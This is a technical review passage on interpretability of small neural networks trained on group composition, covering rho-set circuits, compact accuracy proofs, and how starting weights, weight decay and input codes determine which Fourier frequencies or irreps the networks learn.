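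The projection vector can vary continuously. Two idealised S5 networks illustrate its effect. Both use the five-vector circuit, one with a = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and the other with the same numbers in the order (−1, 2, 0, −2, 1). Both always give the correct answer, with a margin of 1. In each network, the closest rivals are the four candidates that exchange two objects whose intermediate places have numbers in a that differ by 1. In the first network these are places 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5. In the second they are 1 and 4, 1 and 3, 3 and 5, or 2 and 5. The two networks therefore have no closest rival in common for any pair of inputs.

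Their left embeddings are also uncorrelated, because the correlation between b · ρ(x)a in one network and the corresponding function in the other is proportional to the dot product of the two projection vectors, which is zero here. CCA would therefore return zero for these embeddings, even though the networks use the same irrep and the same rho-set. The scores themselves have a correlation of about 0.32.

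Reordering the numbers in *a* renames the five objects, which is a relabelling symmetry of S5, so one network is the other with its elements renamed, as with networks A and B in modular addition. Changing the spacing between the numbers makes a real difference, because the margin equals the smallest gap between any two of them. Counting irreps detects neither change, so it understates how much the weights differ between seeds. It can also overstate how much the networks differ in substance, when renaming the elements would make them identical.

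### Proving that a network is accurate

Wu and colleagues required their description to produce a compact proof, rather than relying on a good fit between weights and formulas. A compact proof is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy with less computation than trying every input.

Their program takes the trained weights and a description of each unit: its irrep, rho-set and vectors. It uses the description to build an idealised network that follows the formulas exactly. The idealised margin does not depend on the inputs, so a single run gives it for all 14,400 pairs. For each pair, the program calculates an upper limit on how far the real logits can deviate from the idealised ones. If the margin is 1 and the limit is 0.6, the real network must answer that pair correctly. If the limit is 1.3, the pair doesn't count, even if the network answers it correctly. The guaranteed accuracy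 is the proportion of pairs whose limit is below the margin.

If the description is wrong, the deviations are large and the guarantee is weak, but the guarantee is still true because the program checks the description against the real weights. For a group of n elements and a network of m units, the program takes a number of steps proportional to mn², compared with mn³ for trying every input.

The 100 S5 networks all reached essentially perfect accuracy. The table gives the average guarantee from each method.

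| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100 | 2.20 |
| Rho-set description, all networks | 50.4 | 0.75 |
| Rho-set description, 55 networks with no detected deviation | 91.7 | |
| Coset description | 0 | |

For 45 per cent of the networks, the rho-set description guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, and computing that guarantee was about three times faster than trying every input. For most of the other networks, the guaranteed accuracy was zero. The timing excludes the search for the description, for which Wu and colleagues ran a clustering procedure several times per network and kept the best result. The speed therefore measures how much the description simplifies the network, not how much time a researcher would save.

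Wu and colleagues could not obtain a guarantee above zero from either earlier explanation. In the coset version, the idealised networks had positive margins, but the possible deviations were much larger, and removing the bias from the networks did not help. Although a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, a guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against cosets than it appears, because it may only reflect a poor translation of the informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been unnecessarily pessimistic.

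Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from interventions. Stander and colleagues had altered their S5 networks in several ways, and the effects were consistent with the coset account. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53, a group with no useful cosets, and every effect went in the same direction as in S5. For instance, reversing the sign of one embedding reduced accuracy to zero in both groups, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss in both. These interventions therefore cannot be used to distinguish a coset circuit from other circuits.

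In a further test of the networks that fit the rho-set description, Wu and colleagues replaced all the weights with the idealised ones, and the loss fell in every case. But the guarantees concern only which answer scores highest. Attempts to derive a useful bound on the loss failed, so the proofs establish little about how confident a network is.

### The networks that did not fit

The 45 networks outside the well-explained group showed two kinds of deviation. In some, the projection vector varied from unit to unit, so the change of variables no longer works and the margin can depend on the inputs. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. Their projection vectors still lay in a two-dimensional plane, and nobody has explained why.

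In other networks, some pairs of vectors had no unit. Wu and colleagues suspect that such a network approximates the full sum from a sample of its terms, much as Yip and colleagues' addition networks approximate an integral. Missing pairs were more common when the rho-sets were large compared with the group. Altogether, 48 per cent of the networks trained on S4 and 78 per cent of those trained on A5 deviated from the description.

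All 100 S5 networks were trained on the same data. If every training step used all of it, as in the other studies, the starting weights alone determined whether a network fitted the description. The random seed therefore affects how the units work together as well as which irreps appear.

Marchetti and colleagues write that this work unified the irrep and coset formalisms. That is right for single units, since every S5 network that Wu and colleagues examined had units whose weights were built from one irrep and nearly constant on cosets. If "the same algorithm" means only this, the networks learned it on every seed. If it also includes how the units combine to produce an answer, there is evidence for it on only about half of the seeds. The other networks may run a rougher version of the same circuit or something else, and we can't tell which from their perfect accuracy.

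A theorem supports the same division between single units and their combination. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied simplified networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU and train on every pair. They proved that, from random starting weights, each unit almost surely ends up with a single irrep. Within that irrep, each of the unit's three lists of weights comes from two vectors, and the output weights match the product of the two input matrices. For a real irrep, these relations also force the same vector a to appear on the left and the right. But the theorem treats each unit separately, so it does not imply that different units share a or that every pair in a rho-set has a unit, which are the conditions that failed in the unexplained networks.

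### Two groups with the same characters

In June 2026, Brook posted an experiment on the forum LessWrong that used a different method to try to distinguish between the matrix and coset accounts. It was Brook's first interpretability project and has not been reviewed, but it used many more seeds than most work on the subject.

Brook trained small transformers on two groups of 104 elements. The dihedral group consists of the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon. In the dicyclic group, the elements that correspond to reflections return to the identity after four applications instead of two. Both groups have 29 irreps with identical characters, so any difference in training must come from structure that is not in the characters. For example, 13 of the dicyclic group's irreps are quaternionic, which means their characters are real but their matrices cannot be written with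 real numbers without making the matrices larger.

| | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Quaternionic irreps | 0 | 13 |
| Seeds that generalised, out of 138 | 129 | 112 |
| Median passes through the data before generalising | 18,500 | 37,700 |
| Matrix-versus-trace gap | 0.063 | 0.038 |

In both groups, networks concentrated about 80 per cent of their embedding on four or five of the 29 irreps. The seed, which set the starting weights and the training split, also affected whether a network generalised within 80,000 passes. Seventeen of the networks trained on the dicyclic group had memorised their training data but not generalised by then.

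In 94 of the 105 seeds that generalised on both groups, the dicyclic network formed its quaternionic irreps no earlier than its real ones, typically about 10,500 passes later and close to the point of generalisation. Brook presents this as a correlation, but part of it is mathematically unavoidable. The other 16 irreps assign the identity matrix to the group's only element of order two, so they cannot distinguish an answer from its product with that element, and a network needs at least one quaternionic irrep to solve the task. It is still unclear why these irreps take longer to learn. Wu and colleagues found in preliminary work that the weight matrices of quaternionic units have rank four instead of one, which would make them more complex. The delay may also depend on network size, since it disappeared in a trial that used networks four times as wide and four seeds per group.

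Brook tested the coset account by training linear probes to predict which coset the product belongs to from a network's activity. The probes often succeeded completely, but they did no better than a reference built from the irreps the network had kept. Brook concludes that this rules out a coset advantage.

That conclusion is too strong, because the probes covered only the seven proper normal subgroups, those whose left and right cosets coincide. The coset account relies heavily on subgroups that are not normal. In S5, the only normal subgroup besides the whole group and the identity is A5, so the same restriction would leave only the sign to test. In the dihedral group, the restriction excludes the subgroups generated by single reflections. A unit built from a rho-set would also add nothing beyond its irrep, since its sensitivity to cosets comes from the irrep. Wu and colleagues' account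 therefore predicts the null result, which does not show that the units are insensitive to cosets.

McCracken, Wei and colleagues also report cosets in the same family of groups. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, they find that units' inputs concentrate on exact and approximate ones. A Fields Institute talk abstract, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, goes further and claims that the conflicting circuit descriptions all describe the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. This is a rival way to combine the accounts, and it is more abstract than rho-sets.

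Brook's other measure, the matrix-versus-trace gap, is the proportion of the logits' variance that the full matrices of xyz⁻¹ explain beyond their traces. The dihedral gap was larger in 70 of the 105 matched seeds, and 31 seeds of a network without attention showed a difference in the same direction. Brook had predicted the opposite and has no explanation for the result. A smaller comparison of 27 matched seeds had found no significant difference (p = 0.25).

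Brook's claim that any network that generalises needs matrix structure beyond the character is true of the computation but not of the final scores, which the gap measures. An exact GCR network and an exact rho-set circuit would both have a gap of zero. The GCR network scores candidates by characters alone. The rho-set circuit's scores depend on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which can still vary with x when xyz⁻¹ is fixed, but averaging over x leaves only the character to fit. The gap therefore cannot be used to tell the two circuits apart, and a value above zero must come from something in the trained networks that neither ideal circuit contains.

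The dicyclic group allows a sharper test than either measure. Twelve of its 13 quaternionic irreps are faithful, and in these only the identity fixes any nonzero vector, so weights built from one of them cannot be constant on any coset with more than one element. If dicyclic networks rely on units with such weights, those units cannot be detecting exact cosets, though they could still be detecting approximate ones.

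## How the starting weights select frequencies

No frequency is special in addition modulo a prime p, because multiplying every number by any u that is not a multiple of p relabels the numbers without changing the task, and turns frequency k into uk. The doubling modulo 13 described earlier is an example. The random choices of a training run must therefore determine which frequencies a network learns, but the symmetry limits how those frequencies can be distributed over many seeds.

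### What the symmetry implies for addition

Suppose a network has learned the set of frequencies K. Now give every number a new name, from the starting weights onwards, by moving its row of the embedding and its output score to the position of the new name. The renamed network learns uK, the set K with every frequency multiplied by u. It is exactly as likely to occur as the original under three conditions:

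- The starting weights for every number come from the same distribution.
- The training pairs are a random sample that ignores the names.
- The optimiser applies the same rule to every weight, wherever it sits in the table.

The networks in these studies generally meet the first and third conditions, which makes K and uK equally likely. For any two frequencies, some multiplier u turns one into the other, so each frequency is equally likely to be learned. If networks trained on addition modulo 113 learn four frequencies on average, each of the 56 possible frequencies has a 1 in 14 chance of being learned.

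Whole sets of frequencies need not be equally likely. For example, when p = 13, the 15 possible pairs of frequencies fall into three classes, and multiplication modulo 13 always takes a pair to one in the same class.

| Pairs in the class | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| {1, 5}, {2, 3}, {4, 6} | 3 |
| {1, 2}, {2, 4}, {4, 5}, {3, 5}, {3, 6}, {1, 6} | 6 |
| {1, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {1, 3}, {2, 6} | 6 |

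Training could strongly favour the first class, which has the largest margin, without favouring any frequency. If every network learned one of that class's three pairs, chosen at random, each frequency would appear in a third of networks, just as it would if the pairs were drawn at random from all 15. Counts of single frequencies therefore cannot show whether training favours certain combinations. Yip and colleagues found an even spread of frequencies across 151 networks, as the symmetry requires, but this does not show whether training favours sets with large margins.

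The symmetry also means that, for p = 113, two independent networks that learn m and n frequencies share mn/56 of them on average, even if training favors particular combinations. The overlap among the five networks that Nanda and colleagues compared was close to this figure. The three frequencies that two of their networks shared for p = 109 also cannot reflect a general preference for those frequencies.

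The sample of pairs in a training split can make networks more likely to learn some frequencies than others. If so, networks trained on the same split would share more frequencies on average than networks trained on separate splits. Comparing the two averages would show whether the split matters.

This argument is deduced from the symmetry of the task, not from experiments. The nearest published result is a theorem in the paper on group composition by He and colleagues. For simplified networks and commutative groups, it shows that each non-trivial irrep is equally likely to win in a given hidden unit. The theorem also covers composite moduli, where the symmetry is weaker because the multiplier must share no factor with the modulus. For example, no renaming turns frequency 1 into frequency 2 modulo 66, so the symmetry allows the bias towards exact cosets that McCracken and colleagues found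 for that modulus.

### What the symmetry implies for other groups

In some groups, a relabelling symmetry can turn an irrep ρ into a different irrep. The new irrep assigns each element the matrix that ρ assigned to that element's new name. This cannot happen in S5, because relabelling leaves all its characters unchanged. The symmetry therefore allows the unequal counts that Chughtai and colleagues found across 50 seeds, but does not explain them. They must result from differences in how easily a network can learn and use each irrep.

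S6 is the only group of permutations of n objects, for any n, with a relabelling that does more than rename the objects. This relabelling exchanges the 15 single swaps with the 15 permutations made of three separate swaps. The character of the standard irrep, which has five dimensions, is 3 for a single swap and −1 for three separate swaps. Another five-dimensional irrep has these values the other way round, so the relabelling exchanges the two. In total, six of the ten non-trivial irreps form three exchangeable pairs:

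- the standard irrep and its partner;
- the products of these two with the sign;
- the two ten-dimensional irreps.

The sign, both nine-dimensional irreps and the 16-dimensional irrep stay where they are.

Networks trained on S6 should therefore learn the two members of each pair equally often, provided each seed draws a new training split. This prediction does not depend on which algorithm the networks use. It is easily confused with the false claim that the standard irrep and its product with the sign must be equally common. The four S6 transformers of Chughtai and colleagues all relied on the same five-dimensional irrep. This does not contradict the prediction, because four networks that each used only one member of a pair, chosen at random, would all agree one time in eight.

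A similar test on the group A5 would take less compute, because A5 has 3,600 pairs of elements, compared with 518,400 for S6. Renaming A5's elements through conjugation by an odd permutation swaps its two three-dimensional irreps, so these should also be equally common. An imbalance in either group over many seeds would mean that something in the training set-up depends on the elements' names.

### Which frequencies survive in a whole network

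A particular set of starting weights breaks the symmetry. To measure by how much, Ding and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59, which has 29 frequencies, using 80 per cent of the pairs and strong weight decay. They defined a frequency's signal as the squared size of its Fourier coefficient in the embedding.

All 29 signals start at a similar size because a table of random numbers contains every frequency in roughly equal strength. In this study, each number's embedding starts as 128 independent draws from a normal distribution. The starting signals therefore typically differ from their average by about 9 per cent, and the strongest is usually a little under 20 per cent above it. By the end of training, three to five frequencies have large signals and the others have shrunk almost to zero.

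To isolate the effect of the embedding, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from the same starting embedding, each with new starting weights in the hidden layers and a new training split. They did this for ten embeddings and calculated how often each frequency survived. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85.

The figure describes survival rates over many runs, so it overstates how well the embedding predicts a single run. Strong frequencies sometimes disappeared, and even networks with the same starting embedding kept different frequencies. The hidden layers' starting weights or the training split must therefore also matter, but the experiment changed both together, so their effects can't be separated.

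A correlation could also arise because some other property of the embedding makes a frequency both strong and likely to survive. To rule this out, the researchers changed only the initial signal of one frequency in the embedding. That frequency survived in nearly every run when they made its signal much stronger than the others, and rarely when they made it much weaker. This is good evidence that the signal itself affects whether a frequency survives.

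They then built embeddings with two strong frequencies and reduced all the others to a signal of one millionth. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker survived more often when its signal was closer to that of the stronger. In some runs, the weaker one did not survive, but one of the nearly absent frequencies grew back and did.

A frequency is also more likely to survive if its signal shrinks less than others in the first few steps, when weight decay shrinks every signal. A linear classifier that used both the initial signal and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 per cent accuracy. But only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so predicting that none survives would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues do not mention balancing survivors and non-survivors before training the classifier. Without that step, its accuracy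 is no evidence that the survivors are predictable, a problem the perturbation experiment does not have.

#### Starting with only one or two frequencies

A finished network needed three of its frequencies, but removing frequencies before training gave a different result. The researchers trained a network normally and noted which frequencies ended up strongest. They then went back to the network's starting embedding, deleted other frequencies from it and trained again.

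| Frequencies left in the starting embedding | Result |
|---|---|
| The strongest survivor | Other frequencies grew back, and the network ended with four |
| The two strongest survivors | The network reached a loss of about 0.0000001 with these two |
| One or two chosen at random | The network struggled and ended with at least three |

Two frequencies can therefore be enough if the network trains with only those two from the start. A network trained with three or more spreads its computation over all of them, and removing one after training damages the network.

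Ding and colleagues conclude that the choice of frequencies is not arbitrary, because the two surviving frequencies worked and two random ones did not. The starting weights may explain only part of this difference. Modulo 59, the 406 pairs of frequencies fall into 14 classes of 29 pairs each. If every frequency has amplitude 1, the margin ranges from about 0.03 in the worst class to 0.34 in the best. The two surviving frequencies had already survived a full training run together, so they may also have been a pair with a large margin. A fair comparison would use random pairs from the same class as the surviving pair.

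#### Resources and timing

More frequencies survived in larger embeddings. Ding and colleagues compare embedding length to the food supply in an ecosystem, which limits how many species can coexist. Another possible explanation is chance differences in the starting signals. These signals typically differ from their average by 25 per cent in an embedding of length 16, compared with 9 per cent at length 128, so the strongest frequencies in a small embedding start with a much larger lead.

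The competition between frequencies is also short. The part of the embedding's change that comes from the loss peaks around step 100 and is close to zero after step 1,000 of 30,000. After that, weight decay causes most of the change. Over the first 1,000 steps, a system of linear equations describes the signals well, with each signal's rate of change a weighted sum of all the signals. In the fitted equations, some frequencies speed up one another's growth and others slow it. But the researchers fit the coefficients to each run after it ends, so the equations can't predict which frequencies will win.

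### How one frequency wins inside a unit

He and colleagues derive equations that predict which frequency will dominate, but only within a single hidden unit. Their networks have no embedding. Each unit has one input weight for each of the p possible inputs and one output weight for each possible answer. Both sets of weights start out random and contain every frequency.

At frequency k, a unit's input weights have the component α cos(wa + φ) and its output weights have the component β cos(wc + ψ), where w = 2πk/p. Squaring the unit's input produces a term in cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), as described earlier. This term supports the correct answer if the output phase ψ matches 2φ. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures the gap between them.

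While all the weights are small, the network gives every answer almost the same probability. Training then increases the average score of the correct answer, and the frequency's contribution to that average is proportional to α²β cos D. Moving uphill on this quantity gives three equations:

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The main text of the paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the proof in its appendix has the plus.)

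Under the last equation, D always moves towards zero. If D starts within 90 degrees of zero, α and β grow from the beginning. If it starts further away, the frequency works against the correct answer, so α and β shrink until D is within 90 degrees. Larger weights speed up both growth and alignment, so a small early lead keeps widening.

For example, suppose three frequencies start with the same α and β but have misalignments of 10, 40 and 80 degrees. Solving the equations gives the following growth in β, as a multiple of its starting value.

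| Starting misalignment | Early | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 40 degrees | 7 | 20 | 24 |
| 80 degrees | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The third frequency keeps growing, but the first goes from 100 to 1,000 so quickly that the others hardly change in that time. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the starting phases determine the outcome. They prove that if all frequencies in a unit start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability, and they give an upper limit on the time this takes. With 11 frequencies and random phases, the best-aligned frequency starts on average 15 degrees from alignment and the second-best 30 degrees. If the starting magnitudes also differ, a large one can compensate for poorer alignment.

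The frequency k enters the equations only through the starting values. All frequencies therefore follow the same law, and each has an equal chance of winning in a given unit, in agreement with the relabelling argument. In these equations, each frequency in a unit also evolves independently of the unit's other frequencies and of the other units, so the winning frequency is determined separately in each unit.

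#### What the proof assumes

This independence holds only while the weights are small. Once the network starts to favour some answers, its probabilities depend on all the units together. The proof also assumes that units square their inputs and that the network trains on every pair, with infinitely small steps and no weight decay. The equal starting magnitudes are also a simplification, since ordinary random weights would make them vary.

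ReLU units follow the predicted behaviour closely but not exactly. In one experiment, He and colleagues started each ReLU unit with a single frequency. That frequency stayed dominant, but small amounts of its multiples appeared, at three and five times the original frequency in the input weights and two and three times in the output weights. Under the equations for squaring units, a frequency absent from both the input and output weights stays absent.

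This leakage may help explain why nearly absent frequencies sometimes grew back in the networks of Ding and colleagues, which also use ReLU. Modulo a prime, every frequency is a multiple of every other, so a single strong frequency can in principle leak slightly into all the others. But those networks have a different architecture, and nobody has tested this explanation on them.

A unit can also fail to settle on one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs starting weights from which training halts with the weights spread evenly over all frequencies. Each frequency accounts for 2/(p − 1) of the total, or about 9 per cent for p = 23. Starting weights close enough to the constructed ones lead to a similar result, so random starting weights produce it with a probability that is above zero but could be tiny. The construction does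 not conflict with the theorem of He and colleagues, which has different assumptions and allows for exceptions.

### A few frequencies or all of them

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a network with 512 ReLU units on all pairs for addition modulo 23. Each unit ended with one frequency, and together the units covered all 11. Ding and colleagues found that only three to five of 29 frequencies survived. The two results are compatible because losing has a different effect in each network. In the first, a frequency that loses in one unit can still win in another, whereas in the second, a frequency that loses disappears from the embedding that the whole network shares.

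Width explains part of the difference. If every unit draws its frequency independently, a wider network is less likely to miss one. With 512 units and 11 frequencies, an average of 46 or 47 units draw each frequency, and the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible. The table applies the same calculation to two other set-ups.

| | He and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | *Grokking Can Be Steered* |
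|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 23 | 59 | 31 |
| Hidden layers | 1 of 512 units | 2 of 100 units | 2 of 256 units |
| Trainable embedding | no | yes | no |
| Pairs used for training (%) | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Frequencies available | 11 | 29 | 15 |
| Expected from independent first-layer units | 11 | 28 | 15 |
| Found | 11 | 3 to 5 | a small set |

If each unit's frequency were selected independently, even 100 units would cover nearly all 29 frequencies. The 512 units in Nanda and colleagues' transformer would probably have covered all 56, but that network used five. So narrow layers cannot be the main reason networks use so few frequencies. Something must make the units' frequencies depend on one another, or later remove most of the frequencies that first dominate.

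Inactive units are not enough to explain why a network relies on few frequencies. In its standard set-up, *Grokking Can Be Steered* finds that about 84 of the 256 units in the first layer end up nearly unused. When the paper rescales the gradients so that every unit receives a learning signal of the same size, nearly all 256 units come into use, but the network still relies on a small set of input frequencies. The number of units in use varies little between seeds but considerably with the training method.

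Weight decay is a stronger candidate. When Ding and colleagues turned it off, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise, so weight decay is necessary for the selection in their networks. As they increased it from zero, the number of surviving frequencies gradually fell.

In a network with one hidden layer and no embedding, however, weight decay gives little reason to drop whole frequencies. Each unit pays for its own weights, and the cost is the same whether or not other units share its frequency. He and colleagues calculated how well 128 idealised units of fixed size perform when they divide themselves among different numbers of frequencies modulo 23:

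| Frequencies in use | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| 11 | 0.000000000000007 |

For the same total weight, using every frequency gives by far the lowest loss. Variety among the units helps a network like this, and reducing it has no offsetting benefit.

A shared embedding may reduce the number of frequencies a network learns. The network has to maintain a circle of numbers in the embedding for every frequency it uses, and weight decay penalizes that circle equally however many units read from it. A frequency that only a few units use may then increase the weight penalty more than it reduces the prediction loss, while more units may come to use a widely used frequency because its circle already exists. A second hidden layer could have a similar effect, since its units all read from the same first layer. McCracken and colleagues found fewer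 frequencies when they added an embedding or a second hidden layer, but could not explain why. This reasoning is a plausible but unproven explanation.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports another case of full coverage, in a network that adds four numbers modulo 47. The network has one hidden layer of 2,944 units, the width at which the paper's theorem guarantees that the ideal solution uses all 23 frequencies. After training, the units were spread almost evenly over these frequencies. The network is wide and shallow, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

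The training split is the least certain factor. A network trained on every pair has no unseen pairs to get wrong, so it can keep whatever its units first learn. With a split, it can fit the training pairs using a mixture of frequencies and memorised detail, which weight decay then trims. He and colleagues also trained a network on 75 per cent of the pairs with strong weight decay. By the end of memorisation, around step 2,200, one frequency already stood out in each unit, and weight decay later removed what was left of the others. In this run, they measured how concentrated each unit was, but not how many frequencies the whole network kept. The run therefore confirms that frequencies still compete within units under a split and weight decay, but not that these two alone would reduce the 11 frequencies to a few.

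## When the choice narrows: wide networks and structured inputs

Networks trained from different seeds should learn the same set of features under either of two conditions. The first is that the network has room for every frequency and there is no benefit to leaving any out, so it always learns all of them. The second is that some frequencies are stronger than others in the inputs, so training favours the same ones whatever the seed. Theorists have proved versions of both claims for simplified networks.

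### The largest margin needs every frequency

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which network achieves the largest margin for a given weight size. Their networks have one hidden layer, no embedding and no biases. Each hidden unit has an input weight u for every left input, an input weight v for every right input and an output weight w for every answer. For inputs a and b, the unit adds (u_a + v_b)² × w_c to the logit of answer c. Doubling all the weights multiplies every logit by eight without changing any answer, so margins are comparable only between networks of equal weight size. The paper measures this size with the L₂,₃ norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of the units' weight vectors, where each vector contains all of one unit's input and output weights.

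The theorem concerns addition modulo p with training on all pairs. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, every solution with the largest possible margin has two properties:

- Each unit's input and output weights contain a single frequency.
- Every frequency appears in at least one unit.

The required width works out at eight units per frequency, or 448 units for p = 113.

Leaving out a frequency reduces the margin. Suppose the logits are a weighted sum of cosines whose amplitudes add up to 1. At frequency k, an answer that is off by d scores below the correct one by the amplitude times 1 − cos(2πkd/p). Averaged over the p − 1 wrong answers, this gap is the amplitude times p/(p − 1) for every k, so the average total gap is p/(p − 1) whichever frequencies the network uses. The margin is the smallest total gap, so it cannot exceed this average. It equals the average only if all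 wrong answers score the same, which requires all frequencies to have equal amplitude.

For p = 13, with the total amplitude of 1 divided equally among the frequencies in use, the margins are:

| Frequencies in use | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.656 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0.783 |
| Any five | 0.906 |
| All six | 1.083 |

The published proof by Morwani and colleagues also uses an average, replacing the highest wrong logit with a weighted average of the wrong logits. Unlike a maximum, an average splits into separate contributions from each unit, so they can look for the best single unit, which has one frequency. They then combine such units into a network where the margin computed with the average equals the true margin.

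The theorem matters only if training reaches this optimum. The paper relies on an older result by Wei and colleagues, which shows that as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the networks that minimise the penalised loss approach the largest margin. Gradient descent could still stop at a worse network, but in the experiments, a squaring network trained with the L₂,₃ penalty did approach the predicted maximum. Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that fits every pair without being sparse in its frequencies, and its margin is lower.

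At the maximum, the set of frequencies has to be the same for every seed, but seeds can still differ in which unit has which frequency, in the phases, and in how many units share a frequency.

### Why five frequencies are not a counterexample

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed has 512 hidden units, more than the theorem's 448, but it used only five of the 56 frequencies. The theorem doesn't apply to this transformer because it has ReLU units, attention, a trainable embedding and ordinary weight decay, and was trained on only 30 per cent of the pairs. These differences alone don't explain why it used so few frequencies, but the way the weight penalty grows with the output suggests one reason.

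In the squaring network, logits grow with the cube of the weights, and the L₂,₃ norm also sums cubes. Doubling the output therefore doubles the penalty, whether the extra output comes from enlarging one unit or adding a second. Ordinary weight decay sums squares, so enlarging a unit to double its output would multiply the penalty by only 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, whereas adding a second unit of the same size would double it. Weight decay would therefore favour a few large units, while the L₂,₃ norm does not.

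For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no embedding, ordinary weight decay is already neutral, because their logits grow with the square of the weights. A trainable embedding changes this by adding a third set of weights that multiplies the other two. Doubling the amplitude of one frequency then multiplies the weight-decay penalty by 1.59, while adding another frequency of the same amplitude doubles it. Using fewer frequencies therefore lowers the penalty per unit of amplitude, but fewer frequencies need more amplitude to reach a given margin.

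The table shows how these two effects trade off for addition modulo 113. It gives the penalty an idealised network would incur to reach the same margin as a network that uses all 56 frequencies, relative to that network's penalty. Each network divides its amplitude equally among its frequencies.

| Frequencies in use | Penalty without an embedding | Penalty with a trainable embedding |
|---|---|---|
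| 14 | 653 | 19.7 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 2.09 | 0.73 |
| All 56 | 1 | 1 |

Without an embedding, using every frequency gives the lowest penalty. With an embedding, the penalty for the main network's five frequencies is about a quarter lower than for all 56, while the penalty for a single frequency is still far too high. This is consistent with the drop in frequencies that McCracken and colleagues saw when they added an embedding. However, the calculation covers only ideal networks, ignores attention and the training split, and assumes that training finds the solution with the lowest penalty.

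### Groups other than addition

Morwani and colleagues extend their method to groups whose irreps can all be written with real matrices. These include all the permutation groups but not the dicyclic group in Brook's experiment. The features of the largest-margin networks for these groups again correspond to irreps. The averaging argument above does not apply directly, because irreps of different dimensions need different amounts of weight.

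They also need very different numbers of units. Marchetti and colleagues construct squaring networks that compute products of two group elements exactly, using 12d³ hidden units for a real irrep of dimension d. For all six non-trivial irreps of S5, this comes to 7,140 units:

| Irreps of S5 | Units for each |
|---|---|
| Sign | 12 |
| Standard, and standard times sign | 768 |
| Both five-dimensional irreps | 1,500 |
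| Six-dimensional | 2,592 |

These widths are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the rho-set circuit that Wu and colleagues found uses 25 ReLU units to compute with the standard irrep. But the S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues had only 128 hidden units, so the absence of the six-dimensional irrep from all 50 does not contradict a theory of wide networks. A fair test would repeat the 50 seeds at widths in the thousands and count the irreps again.

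### Inputs that favour some frequencies

In all the networks so far, the inputs are one-hot vectors. Marchetti and colleagues replace these with codes that can contain some irreps more strongly than others. For addition modulo *p*, they choose one list of *p* numbers as the code for 0, and shift it by *a* places to get the code for *a*. The network receives the codes of the numbers to be added and learns to output the code of their sum, with squared error as the loss.

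Their analysis uses a framework called alternating gradient flows, which Kunin and colleagues introduced in 2025. It describes two-layer networks whose starting weights are close to zero. At first every hidden unit is dormant, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Training then alternates between two phases:

1. Each dormant unit slowly turns towards the direction in which its output would correlate most strongly with the remaining error. The loss hardly changes.
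2. The units with the best direction suddenly grow. Together with the units that are already active, they reduce the error, and the loss drops.

The remaining error no longer contains what the active units have learned, so the dormant units turn towards a feature not yet learned. The loss curve has plateaus separated by sharp drops.

For group tasks, Marchetti and colleagues prove that the best direction for a dormant unit always lies in a single irrep. When the network adds two numbers modulo an odd p, this irrep is the strongest frequency in the code that the network has not yet learned.

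Take addition modulo 7, with frequencies 1, 2 and 3, and let the code for 0 have the entries

cos(2πg/7) + 3cos(4πg/7) + 2cos(6πg/7), for g = 0 to 6.

Rounded to two decimal places, the list is 6, −1.85, −1.68, 0.52, 0.52, −1.68, −1.85. A unit's best possible correlation with a frequency grows with the cube of that frequency's amplitude in the code, while the drop in the loss grows with its square. The loss starts at 24.5.

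| Order | Frequency | Amplitude in the code | Best correlation, relative to frequency 1 | Loss after learning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 27 | 8.75 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1.75 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the theory, every seed leads to this order and the same three final frequencies if the network is wide enough. If the code lacked frequency 1, the network would not learn it with any seed. The starting weights would still affect which units learn which frequency and how long each step lasts.

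One-hot inputs, by contrast, leave all the frequencies tied. Marchetti and colleagues explicitly assume there are no ties, so their theorem does not predict an order for one-hot addition. This fits the relabelling argument, because renaming the numbers only reorders the one-hot vectors, whereas with the code above it would change which frequency is strongest.

The evidence for the staircase comes mostly from favourable conditions. Marchetti and colleagues spaced the irreps' strengths well apart in their codes and usually made the lower-dimensional irreps much stronger, because networks tend to learn irreps of similar strength simultaneously. The proof also assumes that active units keep to their irrep while the loss falls. In experiments, this assumption was more accurate with smaller starting weights, so ordinary starting weights probably blur the steps. Networks with ReLU activations learned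 the frequencies in a comparable order, but tanh networks seemed to learn several at once when adding two numbers. The theory depends on the activation function's squared term to multiply the inputs, and tanh has no such term near zero.

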